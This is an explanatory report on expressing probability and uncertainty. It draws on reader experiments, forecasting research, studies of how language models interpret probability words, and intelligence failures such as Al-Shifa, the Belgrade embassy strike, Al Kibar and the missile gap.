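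When a sentence includes the number, readers don't have to look it up or remember it. The bracketed format made the test easy, since participants could copy the range in front of them, but copying still gives readers the writer's number, which is what the writer wants. Even with the range in view, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. A more serious limit is that the experiment didn't test whether people then used the number in a decision.

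The gain was smaller for the IPCC's scale. Putting numbers in the text cut the share of inconsistent best estimates from 53% to 41% in the 2009 experiment. In the multi-country study, it raised average agreement with the IPCC's guidelines from 27% to 40% and made readings in different languages more alike. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the scale, because the IPCC's bands overlap and its extreme terms are more extreme than in ordinary usage. Budescu and his colleagues based an alternative set of bands on how American participants used the words, then tested it on the British and Australian answers. It matched about 40% of them, whereas the official scale matched 26%. A tracker that can choose its own scale could therefore improve agreement somewhat just by picking bands that fit how readers already interpret the words.

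#### Which number, and in what order

Numbers can convey information that a word can't. One group in the 2009 experiment saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's, such as a five-point band for "very likely" instead of a ten-point one. The ranges these readers gave were also narrower, about 11 points wide for "very likely" compared with 23 points in the group that saw the official band. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend that writers treat the official band as a default and narrow it when the evidence allows. Readers can then distinguish a "likely" event at 66–85% from another at 80–90%.

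Readers also seem to give the most weight to whichever comes first, the word or the number. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* discusses an experiment on this by Jenkins and others. People who read "unlikely" tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it, which essentially never happen. "Unlikely (20% chance)" had the same effect. When the number came first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)", the answers fell fairly evenly above and below the correct one.

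The word may be unnecessary if most of the benefit comes from the number. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the data from Wintle and colleagues, raises the option of giving only the numerical range. It cites an experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical intelligence assessment that used NATO's scale. The interpretations of those who saw the range, with or without the word, agreed with the scale significantly better than those of people who saw only the word. Dropping the word would also let analysts choose their own range instead of using one set by the scale.

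Numbers also make it possible to combine judgements. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, point out that experts often have to combine several estimates, but nobody teaches people to do arithmetic with words. Suppose one team judges that a site is "likely" to be finished and another that Company X is "likely" to be its only tenant. On the American scale, "likely" means 55–80%. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are true is between 30% (0.55 × 0.55) and 64% (0.8 × 0.8), which could be "unlikely", "roughly even" or "likely". If both teams had written 70%, the chance would be 49%.

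### Do numbers claim too much precision?

The usual objection to numbers, which Kent's "poets" raised, is false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, warns that percentages convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

Vague wording can do harm too. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

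Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and turn Lowenthal's question into a test. If the difference between 60% and 70% reflects only the forecaster's conviction, then rounding forecasts into broad bands should not make them less accurate, and might make them more accurate by restraining overconfident people. The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament run for the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

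They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and calculated how much the scores worsened.

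| How the researchers rounded the forecasts | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise, top forecasters | Median rise, top forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven bands of the American standard | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two bands, like "we assess that" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

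Superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters in each year of the tournament. The percentage increases in their error from rounding look large because their errors were tiny to begin with. A 98% forecast for something that happens has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding it to 83%, the middle of the top third of the scale, raises the error to 0.028, about 70 times as much.

So the forecasters' extra precision did contain information, but for most people, rounding to the American standard's seven bands lost very little of it. A loss of 0.7% is a weak argument for abandoning the bands. But the calculation assumes that every reader takes the word to mean the midpoint of its band, and the experiments on readers show that this is false. If an analyst means 90% and writes "very likely", but the reader hears 70%, the reader's score when the event happens is 0.09 instead of 0.01 (lower is better).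 Misreading probably reduces accuracy much more than rounding does, and a number in the text avoids both.

The table also shows how much damage analysts do when they state confidence without a likelihood or write only "we assess". It suggests that a scale should have narrow bands at its ends. The American standard has a separate term for 95–99%, while a scale of seven equal bands puts everything above about 86% in one band. The difference between the two was large for the best forecasters.

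Lowenthal's worry has some support at those extremes. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven equal bands, rounding made ordinary forecasters' accuracy worse on average but slightly better at the median. On many questions, forecasters who wrote 1% or 99% would have done better to write 7% or 93%. Elsewhere, the forecasters chose a sensible level of detail. About three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

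It is less clear how far this applies to compute estimates. Forecasts in the tournament were made an average of about 76 days before the answer was known, whereas trackers often estimate when a site will open a year or more ahead. The tournament's questions were also all about the future, while some compute questions are about the present, such as who rents a building now. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to help at least as much with questions about the present, since the analyst doesn't also have to guess what might change, but they had no data to test this.

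Analysts can get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues recount a trial that Alan Barnes ran in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The staff resisted at first, especially to percentages, because they feared readers would think the figures had been calculated scientifically. They got used to the numbers over time, and Barnes reported that the unit paid more attention to its judgements as a result.

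### How decision-makers react

A related fear is that an official who sees "65%" might mistake a guess for a measurement and act on it too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

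In the first of two experiments, participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a programme of aid to local security forces. Some read the analysts' judgements in words and others read the equivalent percentages, such as 65% for "likely". They then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

Numbers didn't consistently make people more willing to act, as they might if they created an illusion of rigour. Among the online participants, support for action was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. In the main group of 208 officials, it was 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance. A second group of 199 officials read only the hostage case. Their support for action was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

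Friedman and colleagues do not call the extra caution an improvement, since acting on incomplete information is sometimes the right decision. The earlier experiments suggest a partial explanation for it. Readers on average take "likely" to mean more than 65%, so those who saw the percentage may have thought the mission had a lower chance of success. That would fit the finding that the effect was largest in the versions that used "likely". But it can't explain all of the effect, because online participants also became more cautious when "50 percent" replaced "even chance", and nearly everyone agrees on what an even chance is.

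In the second experiment, participants judged the chances on a set of foreign policy questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, and the effect was strongest among the people who were worst at the task. Friedman and colleagues had anticipated how this might happen. Someone who wants to leave a little room for doubt may start from 100% and come down to 95%, whereas the same person choosing a phrase might pick "very likely", which extends down to 80%.

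Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found, in a study of 1,894 national security officials, that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Percentages in a tracker carry less risk for its readers than for its writers, who should be wary of using any above 90%. Experts' ranges for quantities may also be too narrow, but checking this requires a record of past estimates.

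### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some communicators leave uncertainty out because they expect the public to trust them less for mentioning it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range.

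The experiments covered topics such as migration and global warming, and tested uncertainty about existing facts rather than forecasts, so they resemble a chip count more closely than the forecasting tournament does. Writing "between 250,000 and 300,000 chips" probably reduces readers' trust in a tracker only a little, and less than writing "about 276,000 chips, although there is some uncertainty". But the participants had no stake in the answers, so a company that disputes a tracker's figure, or an official who wanted a single number, may react differently.

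### When the reader or the writer is a language model

Many people now encounter reports through AI summaries. To write the summary, a language model has to interpret the analyst's probability word and then choose one of its own, and either step can shift the meaning.

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times for the number from 0 to 100 that matched each expression. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, their numbers were generally higher than people's. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%.

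The models also gave higher numbers than people do to "unlikely" and "improbable". A person who reads "a delay is unlikely" in a model's answer will therefore tend to infer a smaller chance of delay than the model assigns to the word. The models gave higher numbers to positive words such as "likely" too. That gap appeared to be about two points smaller, but the statistical evidence for the difference is weak. The models' numbers for opposite words come closer to adding up to 100 than people's do. "Likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

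In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Smaller models did much worse, with average errors of 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 27 for GPT-5.4-nano and 28 for Meta's Llama 3 8B. A program that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. Developers like small models for bulk work such as summaries because they are fast and cheap, so these errors matter more than the models' modest abilities would suggest.

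Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more self-consistent, but they disagreed more with one another. It also introduced strange mistakes. For example, GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, sometimes estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the question, and so rated "almost certain" at 1%.

Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others in which language models gave the same expression a higher probability when they believed the statement it was attached to, a bias much larger than in humans. This could affect how models read news about who uses which chips. For example, a model whose training data ended before May 2026 would have had good reason to doubt that Anthropic rented a data centre from Elon Musk's company, so it might read "Anthropic is likely the user" as a weaker claim than the analyst intended.

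Language models' hedges are not very reliable. Tanneru and others found that models gave nearly maximal confidence scores whether or not their answers were right. Steyvers and others found that people overestimate how accurate models' answers are, and that longer explanations make people more confident in the answers without making the answers better.

Petridis and colleagues tested only isolated words, used one version of each prompt, and relied on a human benchmark from 1990. Their tests also predate the current flagship models, and the better results for larger models suggest that newer ones may do better still. Most importantly, they didn't ask the models to summarise anything, so the size of the errors in real summaries is unknown. But a model that copies "70%" from a report doesn't have to convert a word into a number, and neither does a reader who sees the figure.

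## What happened when agencies were wrong about whose building it was?

Governments have bombed buildings based on judgements about who was inside them and what went on there, and some of those judgements were wrong or badly supported. Clearer probability words might have helped in some of these cases. In others, the problem was that analysts had merged several claims about a building into one, or had never written down any doubt.

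### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing hundreds. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. President Clinton said that day that the factory was "associated with the bin Ladin network" and helped to make materials for chemical weapons. Two days later he said it "was producing an ingredient essential for nerve gas". Both statements appear in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), a D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling on a lawsuit by the plant's owners. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told reporters "There is no question in my mind" that the plant had been making chemicals for the nerve agent VX, according to the website 911plus.

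Berger's own staff had disagreed about the evidence. Two days before the embassy bombings, aides to Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly" had access to VX from a plant in Sudan. Mary McCarthy, the senior director for intelligence programmes, warned Berger that the link between bin Laden and Al-Shifa was "rather uncertain at this point" and that the government would need much better intelligence before it considered any options. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, quotes both. It also found that senior State Department officials believed they had independently received a similar assessment to that of Clarke's staff, though both groups had probably relied on the same report.

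Berger told the commission that he had thought about what would happen if he spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. That reasoning is sound, because if the possible harm is large enough, even a 20% chance that a factory makes nerve gas might justify destroying it. But the size of the harm doesn't raise that probability, and in public the officials argued from near certainty.

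#### One soil sample, three claims

The physical evidence was a soil sample that the CIA had obtained secretly near the plant. It tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical from which VX can be made. A memo to Clinton from April 2000, since declassified, shows how much depended on that sample. Clarke and McCarthy (2000), in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, sent it to Berger for his signature. The reasoning went roughly like this:

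1. The soil beside the plant contained EMPTA, so the plant had something to do with nerve gas.
2. Sudan's Military Industries Corporation ran the country's chemical weapons programme, so the plant probably belonged to the corporation.
3. Bin Laden had given the corporation money, so he had a link to the plant.

The sample therefore supported a claim about what the plant made and, through that claim, others about who owned the plant and who funded it. If the sample was misleading, all three were weaker. The memo also listed some separate evidence for the link to bin Laden. One of his money managers, who defected in early 1998, had claimed that bin Laden had invested in the plant, another source alleged that he owned it, and the plant's general manager lived in a house where bin Laden had once lived.

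Critics disputed the first step. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months before the attack, whereas a legitimate target must be serving a military purpose at the time of the strike. In a report quoted in *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Michael Barletta noted that someone could have stored or transported the chemical near the plant without making it there. Risen and Johnston (1999) reported in *Experts Find No Arms Chemicals at Bombed Sudan Plant* that chemists working for the owner found no traces of weapons compounds in soil, sludge and debris from the site. That evidence is also limited, because the owner's lawyers commissioned the tests and the plant had already been bombed when the chemists tested it.

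#### An owner nobody had looked up

The plant was sold five months before the strike. A 1998 news report, which Riskability's *Case of mistaken identity* (2010) reposted, named the buyer as Saleh Idris, a Sudanese banker living in Saudi Arabia with no record of supporting militants. Berger admitted to Clinton in a memo that officials "were unaware at the time of the bombing" of the transfer to Idris. According to the owners' lawsuit, officials found out within three days.

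Officials then looked for links between Idris and bin Laden. By 2000, the memo could cite sources who described Idris as a financial front man for bin Laden and a member of al-Qaeda's council, along with "a few" who said there was no link. The Independent reported that the investigations firm Kroll had found little to support the accusations. Even if the accusations were true, the information came too late to have been a reason for the strike, and officials had a strong motive to believe it after destroying the factory.

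#### The defence and the consequences

The government has never conceded a mistake. In the 2000 memo, Berger called the strike "the right thing to do", citing a VX precursor (EMPTA) with "no alternative use", contacts between plant officials and Iraq's VX programme, and bin Laden's interest in chemical weapons. The claim about alternative uses is roughly fair, since Barletta's critics and supporters could point to patented industrial processes that use EMPTA, but nobody had documented a product that contained it. Berger also told Clinton that the case rested on "incomplete, but persuasive" information, a more modest claim than he had made to reporters in 1998.

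Clinton, Vice President Gore, Berger, Clarke and the CIA director, George Tenet, all told the 9/11 Commission that their judgement had been right. The commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment. The New York Review of Books described testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, as partial corroboration that the group was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. But that would not show that any were made at the Al-Shifa factory.

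The strike killed one person and, according to the owners, destroyed the source of more than half of Sudan's medicines. The owners sought $50 million and a retraction, and lost every case. The D.C. Circuit refused to judge the wisdom of a military decision, so it never ruled on what the plant had been making. It assumed for the appeal that the owners' account was true. The 9/11 Commission thought the weak evidence, the partisanship of the time and the failure to kill bin Laden probably affected later decisions about using force against him, though Berger said he had not felt constrained.

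### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Clinton had asked for the memo about Al-Shifa after reading that the CIA had disciplined staff over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An American aircraft bombed the embassy on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the military. Zakaria (1999) reported in *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit* that it was the only target the CIA nominated in the 11-week campaign.

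Tenet explained the error to Congress that July, in testimony published as the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). Intelligence officers had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates for the bombing. They consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None marked the directorate or showed the embassy in its current location. One officer then estimated the directorate's position using intersection and resection, techniques soldiers learn for finding the approximate position of a distant point by drawing lines from known ones. The building the officer identified was the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

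#### Why the checks found nothing

Officials ran the coordinates through several databases to see whether any embassy, hospital or school stood nearby. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but every database still had it at the old address, about four miles away. American diplomats had visited the new building. A 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had added the address to the databases, because the report was about something else. Satellite images of the building showed no flags or seals.

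Reviewers at the military's European command and in the Joint Staff then checked the coordinates on the target sheet against those in a database. The two matched because a government mapping analyst had entered the same coordinates in the database. Tenet called this process circular. State Department officials made the same error before Al-Shifa, when they mistook a second reading of one report for a second source.

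How surprising the accident was depends on whether the checks were independent. Three independent checks that each miss an error 10% of the time will all miss it only one time in a thousand. But when all of the checks rely on the same faulty data, an error that gets past the first will probably get past the rest.

Using a method that couldn't single out a building was a more basic fault than the database errors, which Tenet blamed above all. He said the mistake would not have happened if the databases had shown the embassy correctly. But by his own account, they existed to catalogue targets, not buildings to avoid. If the officer had picked out an unlisted block of flats, an up-to-date embassy entry would not have saved the people in it.

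#### What the target file left out

The CIA held three meetings on the target, and nobody at them asked how the officer had found the building. The first guess "took on the mantle of fact", in Tenet's words. The file sent to the military didn't warn that the location was uncertain, so the reviewers assumed it was accurate. A short warning would have been enough to prevent this, such as "We estimated this location from maps that do not show the building. Our confidence in it is low." Tenet told Congress that whoever nominates a target in a city should state how confident they are in its location and why.

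One intelligence officer did have doubts. He came across the nomination by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he phoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that tended to support his doubts, but he left for training before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, the building was on that night's target list. By the time he reached Naples again, the aircraft was already on its way. Officers there thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target.

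China didn't believe the explanation that Pickering presented to its government on 17 June (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, State Department, 1999). In late June, nearly seven weeks after the bombing, many Chinese officials still suspected that NATO had acted deliberately, according to The New York Times. Tenet insisted that nobody had knowingly targeted the embassy. After his testimony, Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that Beijing still refused the apology and wanted those responsible punished. An outsider who didn't know how the checks depended on one another could easily have found it hard to believe that so many had failed in a row.

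### Al Kibar, 2007

The Syrian case went better, partly because analysts divided their judgement into separate claims. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a place American officials called Al Kibar. Seven months later, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials explained what they had known.

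By 2003 the agencies judged that contacts between Syria and North Korean nuclear officials were probably about nuclear work, but they didn't know where it was happening. In 2005 they got indications of a joint project in the region, searched satellite images and found a large building they couldn't identify. Syria had hidden its shape with thin walls and a false roof, and the images showed no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system.

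In the spring of 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building during construction. Analysts first established that the photographs were of this building by matching the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images. They then compared its interior with North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon to determine its function.

They told President George W. Bush four things and rated their confidence in each one separately.

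| Judgement | Confidence when Israel struck | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High | Ground photographs that matched the satellite images |
| North Korea and Syria are cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of contacts |
| North Koreans are helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards | Similar design, a probable cargo delivery, officials in the area |
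| The reactor will make fuel for nuclear weapons | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of the rest of a weapons programme |

The low rating puzzled the journalists at the briefing, because the officials also said they believed the fourth judgement. The reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, so weapons were the only purpose that made sense to them. But a weapons programme also needs a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and they hadn't found one. One official explained that the ratings described how much evidence supported each statement and were "not more or less sure". That is the difference between likelihood and confidence, but the officials never gave a likelihood. A listener who heard only "low confidence it's for weapons" could easily have concluded that the reactor probably wasn't for weapons.

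The split affected the American decision. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked the United States to destroy the building. In his memoir *Decision Points*, Bush recalled replying that he couldn't justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies stood up and said it was a weapons programme. The agencies had only low confidence that it was, so he preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. The officials at the briefing also described options that combined the two to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, so the first judgement mattered most to it, and it attacked without asking for American approval.

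Separating the claims helps explain why the two governments acted differently on the same intelligence. Israel acted on what the building could do, while Bush wanted evidence of what Syria intended. A single verdict of "high confidence in a Syrian nuclear weapons programme", the kind of verdict that had been wrong about Iraq's weapons five years earlier, would have hidden that difference. Reporting the claims separately still had a weakness. The officials said they had told Bush that they believed the reactor was for weapons, but he mainly remembered that they wouldn't vouch for it. If they had added even a rough probability, such as 85%, he would have had to decide whether that was enough.

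The first judgement held up. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, though Syria had denied it and had demolished and buried the remains.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 120 children. According to press reports, mostly citing unnamed officials, the United States was responsible and had the building on file as a military site. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage, says that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in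 a tool not linked to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that commanders ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Accounts differ on the role of Maven, Palantir's AI targeting software. Some officials said that staff had expected it to flag outdated information, while the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. None of this is an official finding, since by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had published no report and the administration had not admitted to the strike. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

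### Three claims that age separately

A statement about a building usually covers which building it is, who owns it and what it is used for, and any of these can be wrong while the others are right. The missiles hit the intended factory in Khartoum, but the United States didn't know who owned it. In Belgrade, the CIA knew what the directorate did but had the wrong building for it. If the press reports are right, the file on Minab gave the right location but listed a function the building had lost years before.

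The claims also go out of date at different speeds. The information on Al-Shifa's owner was five months old, the embassy's address about three years old, and the description of the Minab site at least seven. New satellite images could have corrected only the last, because a new use may change how a building looks, whereas a sale doesn't. An image from yesterday can confirm that a data centre is still standing and has its cooling units, but not that it has the same owner or tenant as last year. Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1, for example, could end without any visible change to the building. Each claim needs the date of its own latest evidence, because a single date for the whole entry, usually that of the newest image, makes the ownership claim look more recent than it is.

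## What happened when agencies overstated counts and weapons programmes?

The strikes in Khartoum and Belgrade hit single buildings, but governments also ask broader questions, such as how many missiles a rival owns or whether it is trying to build a nuclear weapon. One photograph seldom answers these, so analysts infer the answers from factories, purchases and construction sites, much as trackers infer chip counts from cooling units. Several of the best-documented American intelligence failures began with inferences like these.

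### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, the American agencies forecast in CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviets would probably have up to ten ICBMs some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They estimated that the Soviets could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The United States was planning to have 65 by 1961. The projected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

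In the body of the estimate, the drafters said they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to build ICBMs in quantity. They had chosen the figure of 500 "arbitrarily" to work out whether the Soviet economy could support such a force, and concluded that it could, with production peaking at about 40 missiles a month. But the agencies also circulated the conclusions separately. Someone who read only those pages learned that 500 missiles were feasible, but not that the drafters had no direct evidence of preparations to build them.

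The next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian), kept the figures of 100 and 500. It added a footnote saying that they measured Soviet capacity and did "not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

#### Where the number came from

The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the 500 to an earlier mistake, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In the mid-1950s Air Force analysts estimated how many long-range Bison bombers a factory in Moscow could make. They worked out its floor space partly from captured German aerial photographs, and assumed that it ran two shifts, would grow more efficient with practice and would soon be joined by a second factory making the same bombers. They projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, also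 roughly the number they thought the Soviets needed to attack the United States.

CIA economists then found that the bombers' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making bombers in batches of five, not the ten that the Air Force had assumed. According to Kaplan, when the bomber forecast collapsed, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. The drafters wrote only that they had picked the number arbitrarily, which is compatible with Kaplan's account but doesn't prove it.

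#### The forecasts and the count

The forecasts fell as the years passed, but they remained far above the true figure until satellite photographs arrived.

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected by mid-1961 | Dissents |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | None on the number |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Air Force: 185, but many more than the others from 1962 |
| August 1960 | No agreed figure | Air Force: about 200; Army and Navy: about 50; CIA in between |
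| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Air Force: at least 120; Army and Navy: "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Air Force: about 50 |
| Later count | 4 launchers | |

According to the CIA history, the low figures in the February 1960 range matched the output of one missile factory and the high figures the output of two. The range therefore covered doubt about the number of factories, but not about whether Soviet leaders wanted to use their full capacity, which measuring floor space could not reveal. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 those leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first type of ICBM and wait for a better one. The first type was huge, needed a great deal of support equipment and used a fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long.

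Analysts looked for the missing missiles. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a programme of the forecast size would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find traces of them. Most estimators decided that this proved little, because American spy planes had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, claimed in briefings that the Soviets had hidden missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

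An empty search is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more likely to find something that was there. If analysts have photographed a twentieth of the likely places and found nothing, they have learned very little. If they have photographed half, and a force of the forecast size would need 20 scattered sites, the chance that all 20 lie in the other half is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The estimators of 1960 were closer to having photographed a twentieth, but they gave the empty search no weight. The Army's intelligence chief objected to this in the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He argued that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications" and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

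He was right, but his colleagues had reasons to discount him. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force would weaken the Air Force's case for thousands of missiles of its own. The Navy's intelligence chief had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960 and brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy plane flights together. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and information from a Soviet colonel who called the missile gap a hoax. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers and forecast 75–125 for mid-1963, when the true number was 91.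 The analysts had earlier been wrong by a factor of at least 35 when forecasting one year ahead, but they made a good two-year forecast once they could see the construction sites.

#### Who saw which number

Many people who argued about the gap had seen only one agency's figures. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles. They thought these numbers were cautious because they had read estimates of 500. From 1959 they received only Air Force figures and had no way of knowing that the Army and Navy expected about 50.

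In public debate, politicians also compared the number of missiles the Soviets *could* deploy with the number the United States *planned* to deploy, as Greg Thielmann explains in Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, announced that the estimates now described what the Soviets probably would do. This was an improvement, but it looked like a trick, and Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by saying that he meant to find out why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Trackers face the same suspicion whenever a revised definition lowers a total.

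### Iraq's aluminium tubes, 2002

In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very hard aluminium alloy from Hong Kong. The New York Times reported that until then the agencies had agreed Iraq still wanted nuclear weapons but had not resumed its programme, because sanctions and inspections had dismantled the facilities. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Specialists at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have built centrifuges, thought Iraq wanted the tubes for artillery rockets.

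The dispute went into the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which the agencies wrote in about three weeks as Congress prepared to vote on a war. Most of them judged that the tubes, along with attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, were compelling evidence that Iraq was restarting uranium enrichment. They added that, if nobody stopped it, Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Two departments dissented, in different ways:

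- **Energy** thought that the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme, but agreed on other evidence that Iraq had restarted it.
- **State**, through its Bureau of Intelligence and Research, rejected both claims. It saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted the programme, and so declined to predict when Iraq would have a bomb.

Energy's position weakened the dissent, because a reader counting votes saw only one department against the main conclusion. Yet Energy, the department that knew the most about centrifuges, had rejected the main evidence for that conclusion.

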